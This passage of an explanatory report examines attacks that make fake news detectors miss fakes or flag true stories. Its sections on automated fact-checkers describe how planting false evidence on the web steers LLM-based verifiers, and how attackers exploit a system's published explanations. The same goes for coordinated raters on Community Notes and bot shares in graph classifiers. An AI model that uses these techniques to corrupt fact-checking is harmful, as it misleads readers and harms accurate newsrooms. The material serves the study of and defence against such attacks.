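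Another possible explanation is that fake and real posts had different numbers of shares. Posts with few shares are easier to attack. When Wang and colleagues used only crowd workers to promote fake PolitiFact posts, the attack succeeded against the GCN for 30% of posts with fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with 100 or more. On GossipCop the rates were 22% and 2%. The easier direction could therefore differ between the two datasets if fake posts had fewer shares than real ones in PolitiFact but more in GossipCop.

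But the number of shares can't fully explain the reversal. The other two types of network were also harder to fool on widely shared fake posts, yet neither showed a reversal, so the cause probably involves something about the GCN itself.

One candidate is the way a GCN weights accounts. In its standard form, an account that has shared d posts affects a post that has e sharers in proportion to

1 / √(de)

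An account that goes from one share to two therefore loses about 29% of its influence on the first post, whatever the second post is about. Of the other two networks, GraphSAGE doesn't normally reduce an account's influence this way, and the graph attention network learns how much weight to give each account. If bots had been making posts look fake to the GCN in PolitiFact and real in GossipCop, weakening their influence would favour promotion in PolitiFact and demotion in GossipCop. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but someone could by running the attack on a GCN without these weights.

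The better method also depends on the type of network. On fake posts with fewer than ten shares, direct sharing had a higher success rate than indirect sharing against the graph attention network, by 82% on PolitiFact and 148% on GossipCop in relative terms. It worked less well than indirect sharing against the other two networks. An attacker who doesn't know which network a platform uses therefore can't be sure which method to choose or which kind of error will be easier to cause.

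Tong and colleagues cite two later attacks on graphs, both from 2024. One alters the network through which a story spreads, and the other alters the links between users. The title of the second, *Bots Shield Fake News*, refers only to promotion. Demotion through a sharing graph seems to have received less attention, although Wang and colleagues' results on GossipCop suggest it can be just as effective.

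### Crowd ratings

Comments and shares affect a classifier indirectly, but platforms also ask users to judge posts. In Community Notes, for example, users rate the corrections that other users write. Coordinated raters could try to get a misleading note shown on a true story or keep an accurate note off a fake one. Although neither would be an attack on a fake news classifier, readers would see much the same result.

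The requirement that people who normally disagree must both find a note helpful makes it harder for one group to take over. It doesn't protect equally against the two kinds of attack, though. Suppose a platform has two opposing camps of 50 honest raters each and shows a note only if at least 60% of the raters in each camp find it helpful. Here are three invented notes, with the number of dishonest votes needed to change the outcome:

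| Note | Helpful votes in camp A | Helpful votes in camp B | Attacker's aim | Dishonest votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, on a fake story | 45 of 50 | 32 of 50 | block it | 4, all in camp B |
| Accurate, on a fake story | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | block it | 26, all in one camp |
| Misleading, on a true story | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | get it shown | 63, of which 50 in camp A |

Blocking a note is easier than getting one shown, because the attacker only has to break the agreement in one camp instead of winning it in both. If camp A still rejected the misleading note, no number of extra votes from camp B would get it shown. A rule like this therefore protects true stories better than it exposes fake ones, especially when honest raters already disagree about the correction.

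Preparing the accounts may take more effort than casting the votes. A platform has to work out which raters usually disagree, most likely from their past ratings, so an attacker would first need accounts with a convincing rating history in the right camp. Getting a misleading note shown would require accounts in both camps. Someone promoting a hoax may need accounts in only one camp to block a note, and even a day's delay could be enough if most people see the hoax before the note appears.

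## Attacks that plant evidence for automated fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker that looks up evidence relies less on a story's style, but many of its sources are on the open web, where attackers can publish too. An attacker who plants false evidence there may get a false claim confirmed or a true one rejected without changing the story.

### From claim to verdict

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city council has voted to close a hospital. The automated fact-checker may split this claim into smaller questions, such as whether the council met that day and what it decided. It turns these into search queries and retrieves the best-matching passages, often five per search. A language model then uses the passages to produce a verdict and a written explanation. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

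The main verdicts are "supported" and "refuted" instead of real and fake. In a promotion attack, the attacker plants evidence for a false claim that the system would otherwise refute. In a demotion attack, the attacker plants evidence against a true claim, such as an invented denial from the council. Many systems can also return "not enough evidence", and some have a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.

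For either attack to work, the search has to find the planted text and the model has to treat it as true. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that false information can steer an AI system without any hidden commands, and that defences designed to spot such commands don't stop it.

### Fact2Fiction

Fact2Fiction (He et al.) is designed both to pass false claims as true and to get true claims flagged as false. It breaks a claim into the questions an automated fact-checker would probably generate and plants false answers to them. It also uses the fact-checker's explanation of its original verdict to decide what to plant.

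They attacked two systems, DEFAME and InFact, which break claims down in a similar way. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have labelled. Each claim has its own store of web evidence, with 823 items on average, so adding 1% means planting about eight items and adding 8% means planting about 66. He and colleagues attacked only claims that a system had correctly supported or refuted, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. The table shows how many of those verdicts Fact2Fiction and PoisonedRAG, the strongest earlier attack, reversed:

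| System | Planted evidence | Reversed by PoisonedRAG | Reversed by Fact2Fiction | Any wrong verdict under Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

He and colleagues report that Fact2Fiction outperformed PoisonedRAG by 8.9% to 21.2%. Both figures are percentage-point differences measured on DEFAME. In relative terms, Fact2Fiction reversed 27% more DEFAME verdicts than PoisonedRAG did at the 1% level and 50% more at the 8% level.

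A few planted items can have such a large effect because the model reads only what the search returns. At the 1% level, planted text made up 65% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. It made up only 25% of what InFact retrieved, yet InFact's verdicts flipped slightly more often, so the effect doesn't depend only on the share of planted text. Planted commands to give a particular verdict reversed only 19% of DEFAME's verdicts, which fits Schlichtkrull's argument.

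These rates may overstate how well the attack would work against a real service. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When DEFAME used Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead, Fact2Fiction reversed only about 25% of its verdicts at the 1% level. He and colleagues also put the planted text straight into the stored evidence, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a search engine to find it and rank it highly.

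### Success in each direction

He and colleagues don't report results by original verdict, so we can't tell from their figures whether it was easier to get false claims confirmed or true ones refuted. Results from a similar attack give at least a lower limit on success in each direction. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used four collections of claims about general knowledge, science, climate and health. From each they took 50 supported and 50 refuted claims that GPT-4o judged correctly when it read five honest passages. They then planted five false passages per claim.

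With equal numbers of true and false claims, the overall success rate is the average of the promotion rate and the demotion rate. Neither can exceed 100%, so each must be at least

2 × (overall rate) − 1

When GPT-4o read five passages per claim, all of which could be planted, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on average, so each direction succeeded at least 68% of the time. When it read ten passages, at least five of which were not planted, the average fell to 68%, so each direction succeeded at least 36% of the time. Both attacks work, but these averages don't rule out one working much better than the other.

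Older experiments had more trouble with demotion. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) wrote counterclaims to 150 true claims and used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to generate evidence for the counterclaims. This evidence made the fact-checker less accurate, whereas in earlier work planted text had always made it more accurate. The attack still had limited success, partly because GPT-2, when given a counterclaim containing a negation, sometimes produced text that agreed with the original claim. Newer models are much better at writing coherent denials, so true claims have probably lost some of this protection.

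### How much honest evidence stands in the way

An attacker can reverse a model's verdict with far fewer planted passages than there are honest ones. A single ADMIT passage among ten reversed 38% of GPT-4o's verdicts on average.

Wu and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested a defence in which the model judged each passage separately and the majority verdict won. The defence raised the attack's success rate by 21 points on average. A genuine passage often covers only part of a claim, so on its own it may lead to a verdict of "not enough evidence", while the attacker's passages are written to produce a definite verdict. In the hospital example, one genuine article might confirm that the council met and another that the hospital was losing money, while every planted article denies the vote.

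The planted passages also looked like ordinary text. The fake news classifier FakeWatch flagged only 53 of 2,000 of them, so a platform can't count on a text classifier to remove them from its fact-checker's evidence.

Newer models are vulnerable too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three documents for each of 638 claims, then replaced one, two or all three with misleading ones. The most damaging replacements were altered copies of genuine documents, with key facts changed but the style intact. Averaged over both models and four ways of using them, accuracy fell as follows:

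| Altered documents out of three | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 9% |

Accuracy was only 51% even with honest evidence, because there were six possible verdicts, from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain", and only an exact match counted. In the test, each altered document replaced an honest one. A real attacker can't delete other people's articles, but can get a similar effect by pushing them out of the top search results.

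A more elaborate procedure didn't always help. When GPT-5.4 wrote an argument for each side before deciding, a single altered document cut its accuracy from 52% to 9%, while its accuracy fell from 50% to 39% when it judged the evidence directly. Many of the extra errors were close to the right verdict, though. On a scale that gives partial credit for such errors, arguing both sides scored 61 out of 100 and judging directly scored 70.

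### Claims with little or no coverage

Planted evidence works best when there is no genuine evidence to outweigh. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) found that planted text changed verdicts of "not enough evidence" far more readily than verdicts of "refuted", although it made up about the same share of the evidence in both cases. Even a little genuine refuting evidence helped the system resist the attack.

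ADMIT shows the same pattern with a newer model. When GPT-4o judged a claim correctly both from memory and with honest evidence, the attack succeeded 52% of the time. When it answered "not enough evidence" both times, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A flip rate counts only changes from a correct label, so it would leave out the claims that are easiest to attack.

Breaking news could easily fall into this group, although none of these experiments tested it. If one newspaper reports the hospital vote at nine in the morning, a search may find only that article, and the event is too recent to be in the model's training data. Two planted denials would then outnumber the genuine article. By evening, other reporters may have confirmed the vote, and the same denials would have much less influence. The demoter therefore has to act early, which is also when a wrong flag loses the story the most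 readers.

An invented event also has no honest coverage at first, and it may go without any for longer than a real one. Journalists routinely follow up a real council vote, but nobody writes about a vote that never took place unless the false claim has already attracted attention. An obscure hoax may therefore remain easy to promote for weeks, without the refutations that a popular one soon attracts.

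One older attack rewrites existing evidence so that it supports a false claim. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* that this is hard to do when a claim has too little evidence to begin with.

### When "not enough evidence" is enough

An attacker may not need to reverse a verdict if leaving the system undecided is enough. In the Fact2Fiction results at the 1% level, the rate of all wrong verdicts was higher than the rate of reversed verdicts by 13 points for DEFAME and 19 for InFact. These gaps show how often each system ended up undecided. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because the models chose their words partly at random.

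It might seem that an undecided verdict mainly helps someone attacking a true claim, by creating doubt. But it depends on what the platform does with the verdict:

| Change in verdict | If the platform flags only refuted claims | If the platform recommends only supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claim: refuted → not enough evidence | the flag disappears, so the promoter succeeds | the claim still gets no recommendation |
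| True claim: supported → not enough evidence | the claim still gets no flag | the recommendation disappears, so the demoter succeeds |

On a platform that only flags fakes, an undecided verdict is more useful to the promoter than to the demoter, because the story goes unflagged. A demoter could still quote the verdict to readers as a sign that the story was doubtful. An experiment that counts only complete reversals will therefore miss some of the harm in both directions. For GPT-4o reading five passages on general knowledge, counting undecided verdicts as successes raised ADMIT's success rate from 81% to 91%.

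### Contaminated training evidence

An attacker can also contaminate the evidence a fact-checker learns from. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* on two collections, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims and three possible labels, while LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims and six labels. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote five misleading sentences for each training claim, which came to 3.1% of the training evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW.

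The sentences supported false claims and contradicted true ones. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to cover sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers during the pandemic. Among other things, the generated sentences denied this and said that internal audits had found no record of such an appeal.

Qazi and colleagues used two retrievers, the models that search for evidence, and trained a smaller language model, DeBERTa-v3, to give the verdict. They also tested GLAD, a filter they had designed to remove planted sentences. These are the average F1 scores over five runs:

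| Collection and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | Contaminated, with GLAD | Planted sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW the score fell by about half, to below the roughly 0.17 expected from guessing among six equally common labels. The headline loss of 46.9% is a relative drop from a single run, in which F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148. On RAWFC the average losses were about 0.04, similar to the variation between runs.

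Qazi and colleagues don't give the losses by true label, and the direction of the errors is hard to guess because the planted sentences were only in the training evidence, while the evidence for the test claims was clean. During training, the model would have seen confident refutations paired with claims still labeled "true". It could have learned to discount refutations, and then passed false claims that honest sources refuted. Similarly, fabricated support for false claims could have taught it to distrust support and so to flag true claims. Planted text might therefore cause the opposite error from the one it was written to cause.

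GLAD keeps the ten least suspicious of the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim. It treats a sentence as suspicious if its meaning or vocabulary differs from the rest. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, but discarding ten of the 20 at random would already remove 50%. The filter also discards many genuine sentences. If seven of the 20 were planted, as the results for LIAR-RAW suggest, removing 70% of them would mean also removing about five of the 13 genuine ones. This did little harm here, as GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012 on clean evidence.

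It might do more harm to a true story with little coverage, where the only genuine report could be the outlier. He and colleagues tried a filter based on the opposite assumption, that planted passages closely resemble each other. At the 1% level, it cut Fact2Fiction's success against DEFAME from 42% to 26%. An attacker who knew which filter a system used could write the planted text to get past it, but neither team tested this.

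### Should a fact-checker publish its reasons?

If an automated fact-checker gives a verdict without reasons, readers have to take it on trust. If it names its sources, a reader can see that a "refuted" verdict rests on an unknown website, and the newspaper can contest it. The reasons may even expose an attack. In one ADMIT test, OpenAI's o1-mini answered "refuted" but gave reasons that still agreed with the honest evidence.

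The same reasons show an attacker which evidence the system relied on. He and colleagues assume that the attacker can ask for a verdict and read the explanation before planting anything, as people can already do with chatbots such as Grok on X. They measured the advantage by removing one use of the reasons at a time:

| Test | Full attack | Without using the reasons to choose which questions to focus on | Without using the reasons to choose the false answers |
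|---|---|---|---|
| InFact, 1% planted | 46.0% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| InFact, 8% planted | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| DEFAME, 1% planted | 42.4% | 34.6% | 40.9% |
| DEFAME, 8% planted | 63.6% | 59.6% | 59.9% |

The largest advantage, 12.4 points, came when the attacker could plant only a few items and had to choose where to use them. That choice mattered less with more planted evidence. He et al. never removed both uses of the reasons together, so the reasons could help an attacker more than any single gap in the table indicates.

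Still, hiding the reasons would leave most of the danger. InFact's verdicts flipped a third of the time even in the test where hiding the reasons weakened the attack most, and ADMIT never used the victim's reasons. Secrecy would also hurt victims of demotion attacks especially, because a newspaper can't easily rebut a planted source it can't see. On this evidence, a fact-checker should publish its reasons, although it could reasonably delay the details on breaking news, when a few planted items can do the most damage.

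## What a missed fake and a wrongly flagged true story cost

Readers can come to believe a fake story that a classifier misses, or doubt a true one that it wrongly flags. Researchers have measured both effects, usually by showing people headlines or articles and asking what they believe a few minutes later. These experiments don't measure how many readers a true story loses when a platform ranks it lower, because every participant is shown the story.

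### Misleading articles and mistaken warnings

In April 2017, researchers tested both effects on 434 American adults. Participants watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. One version of the article was accurate, one had 11 incorrect details, and one was too vague to help or mislead. Some participants then saw a warning that parts of the article were inaccurate, whether or not this was true. Everyone answered 20 questions about the video afterward.

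On the 11 questions about those details, people who read the vague version without a warning got 59% right. Those who read the false details got 46% without a warning and 52% with one, so a correct warning reversed less than half of the drop. People who read the accurate article got about 75% right, or about 70% with a mistaken warning. On the other nine questions, the mistaken warning lowered their scores by about eight points. Of the two drops from the mistaken warning, only the larger was statistically significant.

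The unflagged falsehoods did more damage in this study than the wrong flag. Readers of the wrongly flagged accurate article were still better informed than readers of the vague one. But the warning also made people rate the accurate article as less credible, which could make them less likely to believe the newspaper's later reports. Unlike most news readers, participants had also seen the speeches themselves, which gave them some defence against both errors.

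### How readers interpret a missing warning

A missed fake may gain credibility from the warnings on other stories. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that if a platform marks some false stories, readers may assume it has checked the rest. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered a headline's rating by about 0.03, while headlines without it gained about 0.01. These effects are small, but the researchers also questioned some of the people who had seen labels, and about a fifth of them thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

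The second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. This time 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each headline:

| Headline | No stamps on any headline | Stamps on three-quarters of the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| Fake, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

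When only some fake stories carried warning stamps, people were more than twice as willing to share the unstamped fakes as the stamped ones. They were also more willing to share the unstamped fakes than to share fakes when no stories were stamped. A hoax that gets past a classifier may therefore be shared more on a platform that shows warnings than on one that doesn't.

Stamps could even increase the sharing of fakes overall if they covered too few of them. If the effects in the table stayed the same at every level of coverage, a platform would have to stamp more than about 32% of fakes to come out ahead:

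0.32 × 16.1% + 0.68 × 36.2% ≈ 29.8%

The real figure is probably lower. Pennycook and colleagues told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. Readers who know that a platform checks very little have less reason to trust an unmarked story.

A third group also saw the word "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. This eliminated the implied truth effect and even slightly reversed it, as people became less willing to share unmarked headlines than when no headline had a stamp. Marking true stories therefore helps against promotion attacks, but it also lets an attacker harm a true story by keeping it from getting a "TRUE" stamp, even if it is never flagged as fake.

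### Errors by an automated fact-checker

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how people react when a language model gets a verdict wrong. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 to check 40 political headlines:

| Headlines | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

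They then recruited a representative sample of 2,159 Americans and asked some which headlines they believed and the others which they would share. Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who saw ChatGPT's answers were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it had labeled false. They were 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines for which its answer was uncertain, and 9.77 points more willing to share them.

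The 95% confidence intervals for the two effects on belief overlap (about 7 to 19 points and about 2 to 16), so the experiment doesn't settle which error does more harm per story. ChatGPT also never called a false headline true, so the experiment measured the effect of an uncertain answer, which isn't quite the same as a missed fake. Calling a false headline true might have raised belief further.

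The wrong flags did more damage in total than the uncertain answers, partly because there were twice as many of them. Averaged over all 20 headlines of each kind, the wrong flags lowered belief in true news by about 2.6 points, while the uncertain answers raised belief in false news by about 0.9 points.

Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly because people became 15.6 points more likely to believe the true ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly widen the gap. A true story that is wrongly flagged instead of getting a good fact-check may therefore lose more than 12.75 points, because it also misses the increase in belief that a confirmation would have brought.

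ChatGPT 3.5 was often unsure because it had no information about the events in the headlines. Current systems can search the web, so ChatGPT 3.5's error rates are out of date. Readers' reactions to a wrong or uncertain verdict have probably changed less.

### Doubt about true stories that nobody flagged

Even correct warnings can make people more sceptical of true news in general. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites survey experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made true ones seem less credible. The experiments took place in 2022 with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

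In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale. Fact-checks that stressed who had made the false claim also lowered belief in unrelated true claims, by about 0.1 points. Results in Poland were broadly similar, but in Hong Kong the effects were mostly not significant. Among the Americans, both effects had disappeared a week later. A single warning may therefore do little lasting damage to trust in other news, although people who see warnings every day could react differently.

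### Why a wrongly flagged story has no visible correction

If a platform misses a fake, fact-checkers can still publish a correction, but they seldom publish the confirmation that a true story needs when readers wrongly doubt it. Wack and Warren analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% were "true", or 11% including "mostly true". The share of "true" verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

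This is partly because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Wisconsin Watch instead answers questions from its readers, and 74% of its verdicts were "true".

Community Notes on X has a stricter limit. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but the note can't get the "helpful" status it would need to appear under the post. X stopped giving these notes any status in March 2022 because raters often said the posts didn't need them, but it later started again. X says it plans to make them eligible for "helpful" status.

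To see whether anyone would want such notes, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post was true. Grok gave definite verdicts on 19,042 posts in their final sample, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Grok makes mistakes, but in a smaller sample, verdicts from the search tool Perplexity matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. So about half of the posts that people questioned were probably accurate.

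X displayed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors had written defending posts in the final sample, even though raters marked these notes helpful more often (61% of the time) than notes that called a post misleading (50%).

If a misleading note appears under an accurate report, other contributors can vote the note down until it disappears, but they can't replace it with one saying that the report is accurate. The report then looks as if nobody had checked it, and people who saw the misleading note may never learn that it was wrong. If a classifier wrongly lowers a story's ranking, readers may not even know that the story was flagged.

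Some of the notes X displays may already be wrong flags. X showed a critical note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok judged slightly more posts true than false, so roughly one in five displayed notes was on a post it judged true. The real share of wrong flags is probably lower. Over a third of the notes on posts judged true didn't dispute the post's main claim but objected to things like its framing or missing context, and in other cases Grok may have been wrong and the note right.

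People who doubt a post can get an answer from Grok, usually within about a minute. But the answer appears under their question instead of on the post, so most readers of the post probably won't see it.

### How common false content is

Estimates of how much false content people see online range from a fraction of 1% to 25%, largely because researchers count different things. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. The table also includes results from spring 2025, which come from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*:

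| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | False or misleading, October 2025 | Also counting abusive and borderline posts, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 34% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% | 27% |
| X | 11% | 11% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 4% |

Borderline posts support a misleading narrative without necessarily making a false claim. Including them and abusive posts nearly triples the figure for X, so the figure can depend as much on the definition used as on the platform.

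These percentages don't mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. Science Feedback and its partners searched for posts on five subjects where misinformation is common: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They chose 500 posts per platform in each country, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. The main figure is

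false or misleading posts / (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

The percentages exclude sports, entertainment and other irrelevant posts. Leaving out the unverifiable posts, which are mostly opinions, would raise the percentages further.

About half of the search terms were neutral, such as "migrants", while the others were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) analysed the spring data and found that the choice of terms could add more uncertainty than the random selection of posts. The stated range for TikTok in October, 22.6% to 27.5%, doesn't include this uncertainty, so it is probably too narrow.

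Older estimates are much lower. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) lists studies whose estimates of misinformation range from 0.1% of people's news consumption in Britain to 6% in the United States. Most of these studies count visits or links to unreliable websites instead of judging individual posts.

*False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises this method for missing false posts that don't link to such a website, which makes misinformation look rarer than it is. The method also treats everything an unreliable website publishes as untrue, which makes misinformation look more common, so the overall estimate could be too high or too low.

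The result also depends on what the researchers compare misinformation with. In the data behind *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025), tweets citing unreliable sources made up 5.6% of people's total exposure to tweets, and tweets citing reliable sources made up 18.3%. Most tweets cited neither. If we count only tweets that cited one or the other, the unreliable share rises to 23%.

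Large engagement numbers aren't enough to measure the harm done by missed fakes. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, discusses twenty fake stories that attracted 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments. That total doesn't show how many people saw the stories or how much other news those people read.

### Does belief in true news matter more?

Acerbi and colleagues argue that if misinformation is rare, getting people to believe more reliable news would improve what they know more than getting them to reject fakes. They built a simple model in which a population scores points for accepting reliable news and loses points for accepting misinformation. If b is the share of misinformation, r the share of reliable news that people accept and m the share of misinformation they accept, the average score is

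(1 − b)r − bm

Acerbi and colleagues assume that 5% of news is misinformation and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, based on earlier experiments. The score, which is accepted reliable news minus accepted misinformation, is then 0.57 − 0.015 = 0.555. If people stopped believing misinformation, it would rise only to 0.57. They report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point would have the same effect. The formula gives about 1.6 points, which is still very little.

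By this argument, making people 1.6 points less likely to believe reliable news in general would cancel the entire benefit of ending belief in misinformation. Wrongly flagging about 12% of reliable stories would have the same effect if each flag lowered belief in a true story by the 12.75 points that DeVerna and colleagues measured.

One reply is that misinformation may not be so rare. At the 25% share that Science Feedback found on TikTok, ending belief in misinformation would be worth as much as a 10-point increase in belief in reliable news. That comparison favors the critics, because the TikTok figure covers only risky subjects and much of the remaining 75% is opinion, not reliable news. But Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that their low estimates leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes, so 5% may be too low for social media.

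Another objection is that the model compares results but leaves out how hard they are to achieve. Acerbi and colleagues call raising trust in reliable sources "a daunting task", and they report that labels showing a source's credibility have had inconsistent effects. They also accept that misinformation may be rare partly because platforms and fact-checkers fight it. They are discussing where to put additional effort and do not argue for abandoning existing measures.

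The model also treats every false belief as equally harmful. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, point out that misinformation can do real harm, for example by changing how people look after their health. If accepting a false story did ten times as much harm as accepting a true one did good, ending belief in misinformation would do as much good as a 16-point gain in belief in reliable news.

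Acerbi and colleagues respond that a reliable story could counter each false one, so believing the reliable story would do as much good as believing the false one would do harm. This argument works better for some stories than for others. If a hoax claims that contaminated water is safe, an accurate warning could do as much good as the hoax could do harm, so wrongly flagging the warning could be as dangerous as missing the hoax. But if someone invents a riot, nobody needs a report that there was no riot until the hoax begins to spread.

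## Where to set the threshold when both labels are under attack

When a platform picks a threshold, it is assuming how many missed fakes do as much harm as one wrong flag, though nobody has measured this. A lower threshold makes more sense the more harm a missed fake does relative to a wrong flag.

### The rule without an attacker

The standard method, which Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the label with the lower expected cost. Suppose a story has probability p of being fake. A wrong flag costs c_FP, a missed fake costs c_FN, and a correct label costs nothing. Flagging the story is a mistake only if it is real, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)c_FP. Passing it is a mistake only if it is fake, so the expected cost of passing is p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

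(1 − p)c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed fake does four times as much harm as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.2. The platform then flags some stories that are probably true, because four wrong flags do no more harm than one missed fake. If a wrong flag does four times as much harm as a missed fake, the threshold is 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so a platform doesn't have to put an absolute number on the harm from either error. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

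The rule needs honest probabilities. Among stories with a score of 0.2, about one in five should really be fake. A classifier trained on a collection that is half fake won't meet this condition on a platform where fakes are rare. Elkan shows how to correct for the difference, assuming that fake and real stories otherwise look the same in both places. If b is the share of fakes in the training data and b′ the share on the platform, then

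corrected odds = original odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where the odds are p / (1 − p). With b = 0.5 and b′ = 0.02, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of only about 7.5%. To apply a threshold of 0.2 to the true probability, the platform would have to flag only stories that score above about 0.92.

An attack makes the classifier's probabilities inaccurate in ways this correction can't fix. Suppose 10,000 stories score 0.05 and 500 of them are fake, as the score implies. If promoters push another 900 fakes down to the same score, 1,400 of the 10,900 stories are fake, or about 13%. Demoters push true stories up to high scores, which makes a high score weaker evidence that a story is fake. The platform could re-estimate the probabilities from newly checked stories, but the attackers may have changed their methods by then.

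### The expected cost under attack

Let π be the base rate, m the share of fakes that the classifier misses without an attack, and w the share of real stories that it wrongly flags. Promoters attack a share a_P of the fakes it catches and succeed at a flip rate of r_P among those they attack. Demoters attack a share a_D of the real stories it passes, with a flip rate of r_D. The two error rates become

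missed fakes: m + (1 − m) × a_P × r_P

wrong flags: w + (1 − w) × a_D × r_D

and the expected cost per story is

π × c_FN × [m + (1 − m) × a_P × r_P] + (1 − π) × c_FP × [w + (1 − w) × a_D × r_D]

The threshold affects m, w and both flip rates. If the attacks change each story's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the threshold, raising the threshold can only increase the number of fakes that get through and reduce the number of real stories wrongly flagged. This helps promoters and hinders demoters, as in the margin example.

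Flip rates can be misleading when a platform compares thresholds. Suppose two fakes score 0.60 and 0.95, and an attack lowers each score by 0.30. At a threshold of 0.50, the first flips and the second holds, so the promotion flip rate is 50%. At 0.62, the classifier misses the first fake even without an attack, and the second falls only to 0.65, so the flip rate is zero. The platform misses one fake in both cases, so it should count all errors under attack when choosing between thresholds.

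A platform that expects mostly promotion attacks has reason to lower its threshold only if that would stop some of them. If attackers can give a fake story any score they like, a lower threshold only gets more real stories flagged. Likewise, if attackers can give a real story any score they like, raising the threshold to counter demotion only lets more fake stories through.

### A million stories

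Suppose a platform checks a million stories, of which 2% are fake. Its classifier catches 18,000 of the fakes and misses 2,000 (10%). It also wrongly flags 49,000 real stories (5%). Although it classifies 95% of real stories correctly, 73% of its 67,000 flags are wrong, because real stories are so much more common than fake ones.

Now add both attacks. Promoters attack 10% of the 18,000 fakes that the classifier catches and succeed half the time. Demoters attack only 0.1% of the 931,000 real stories that it passes, with the same flip rate:

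| Error | Without attacks | Added by attacks | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fakes | 2,000 | 900 | 2,900 | 45% |
| Wrong flags | 49,000 | 466 | 49,466 | 1% |

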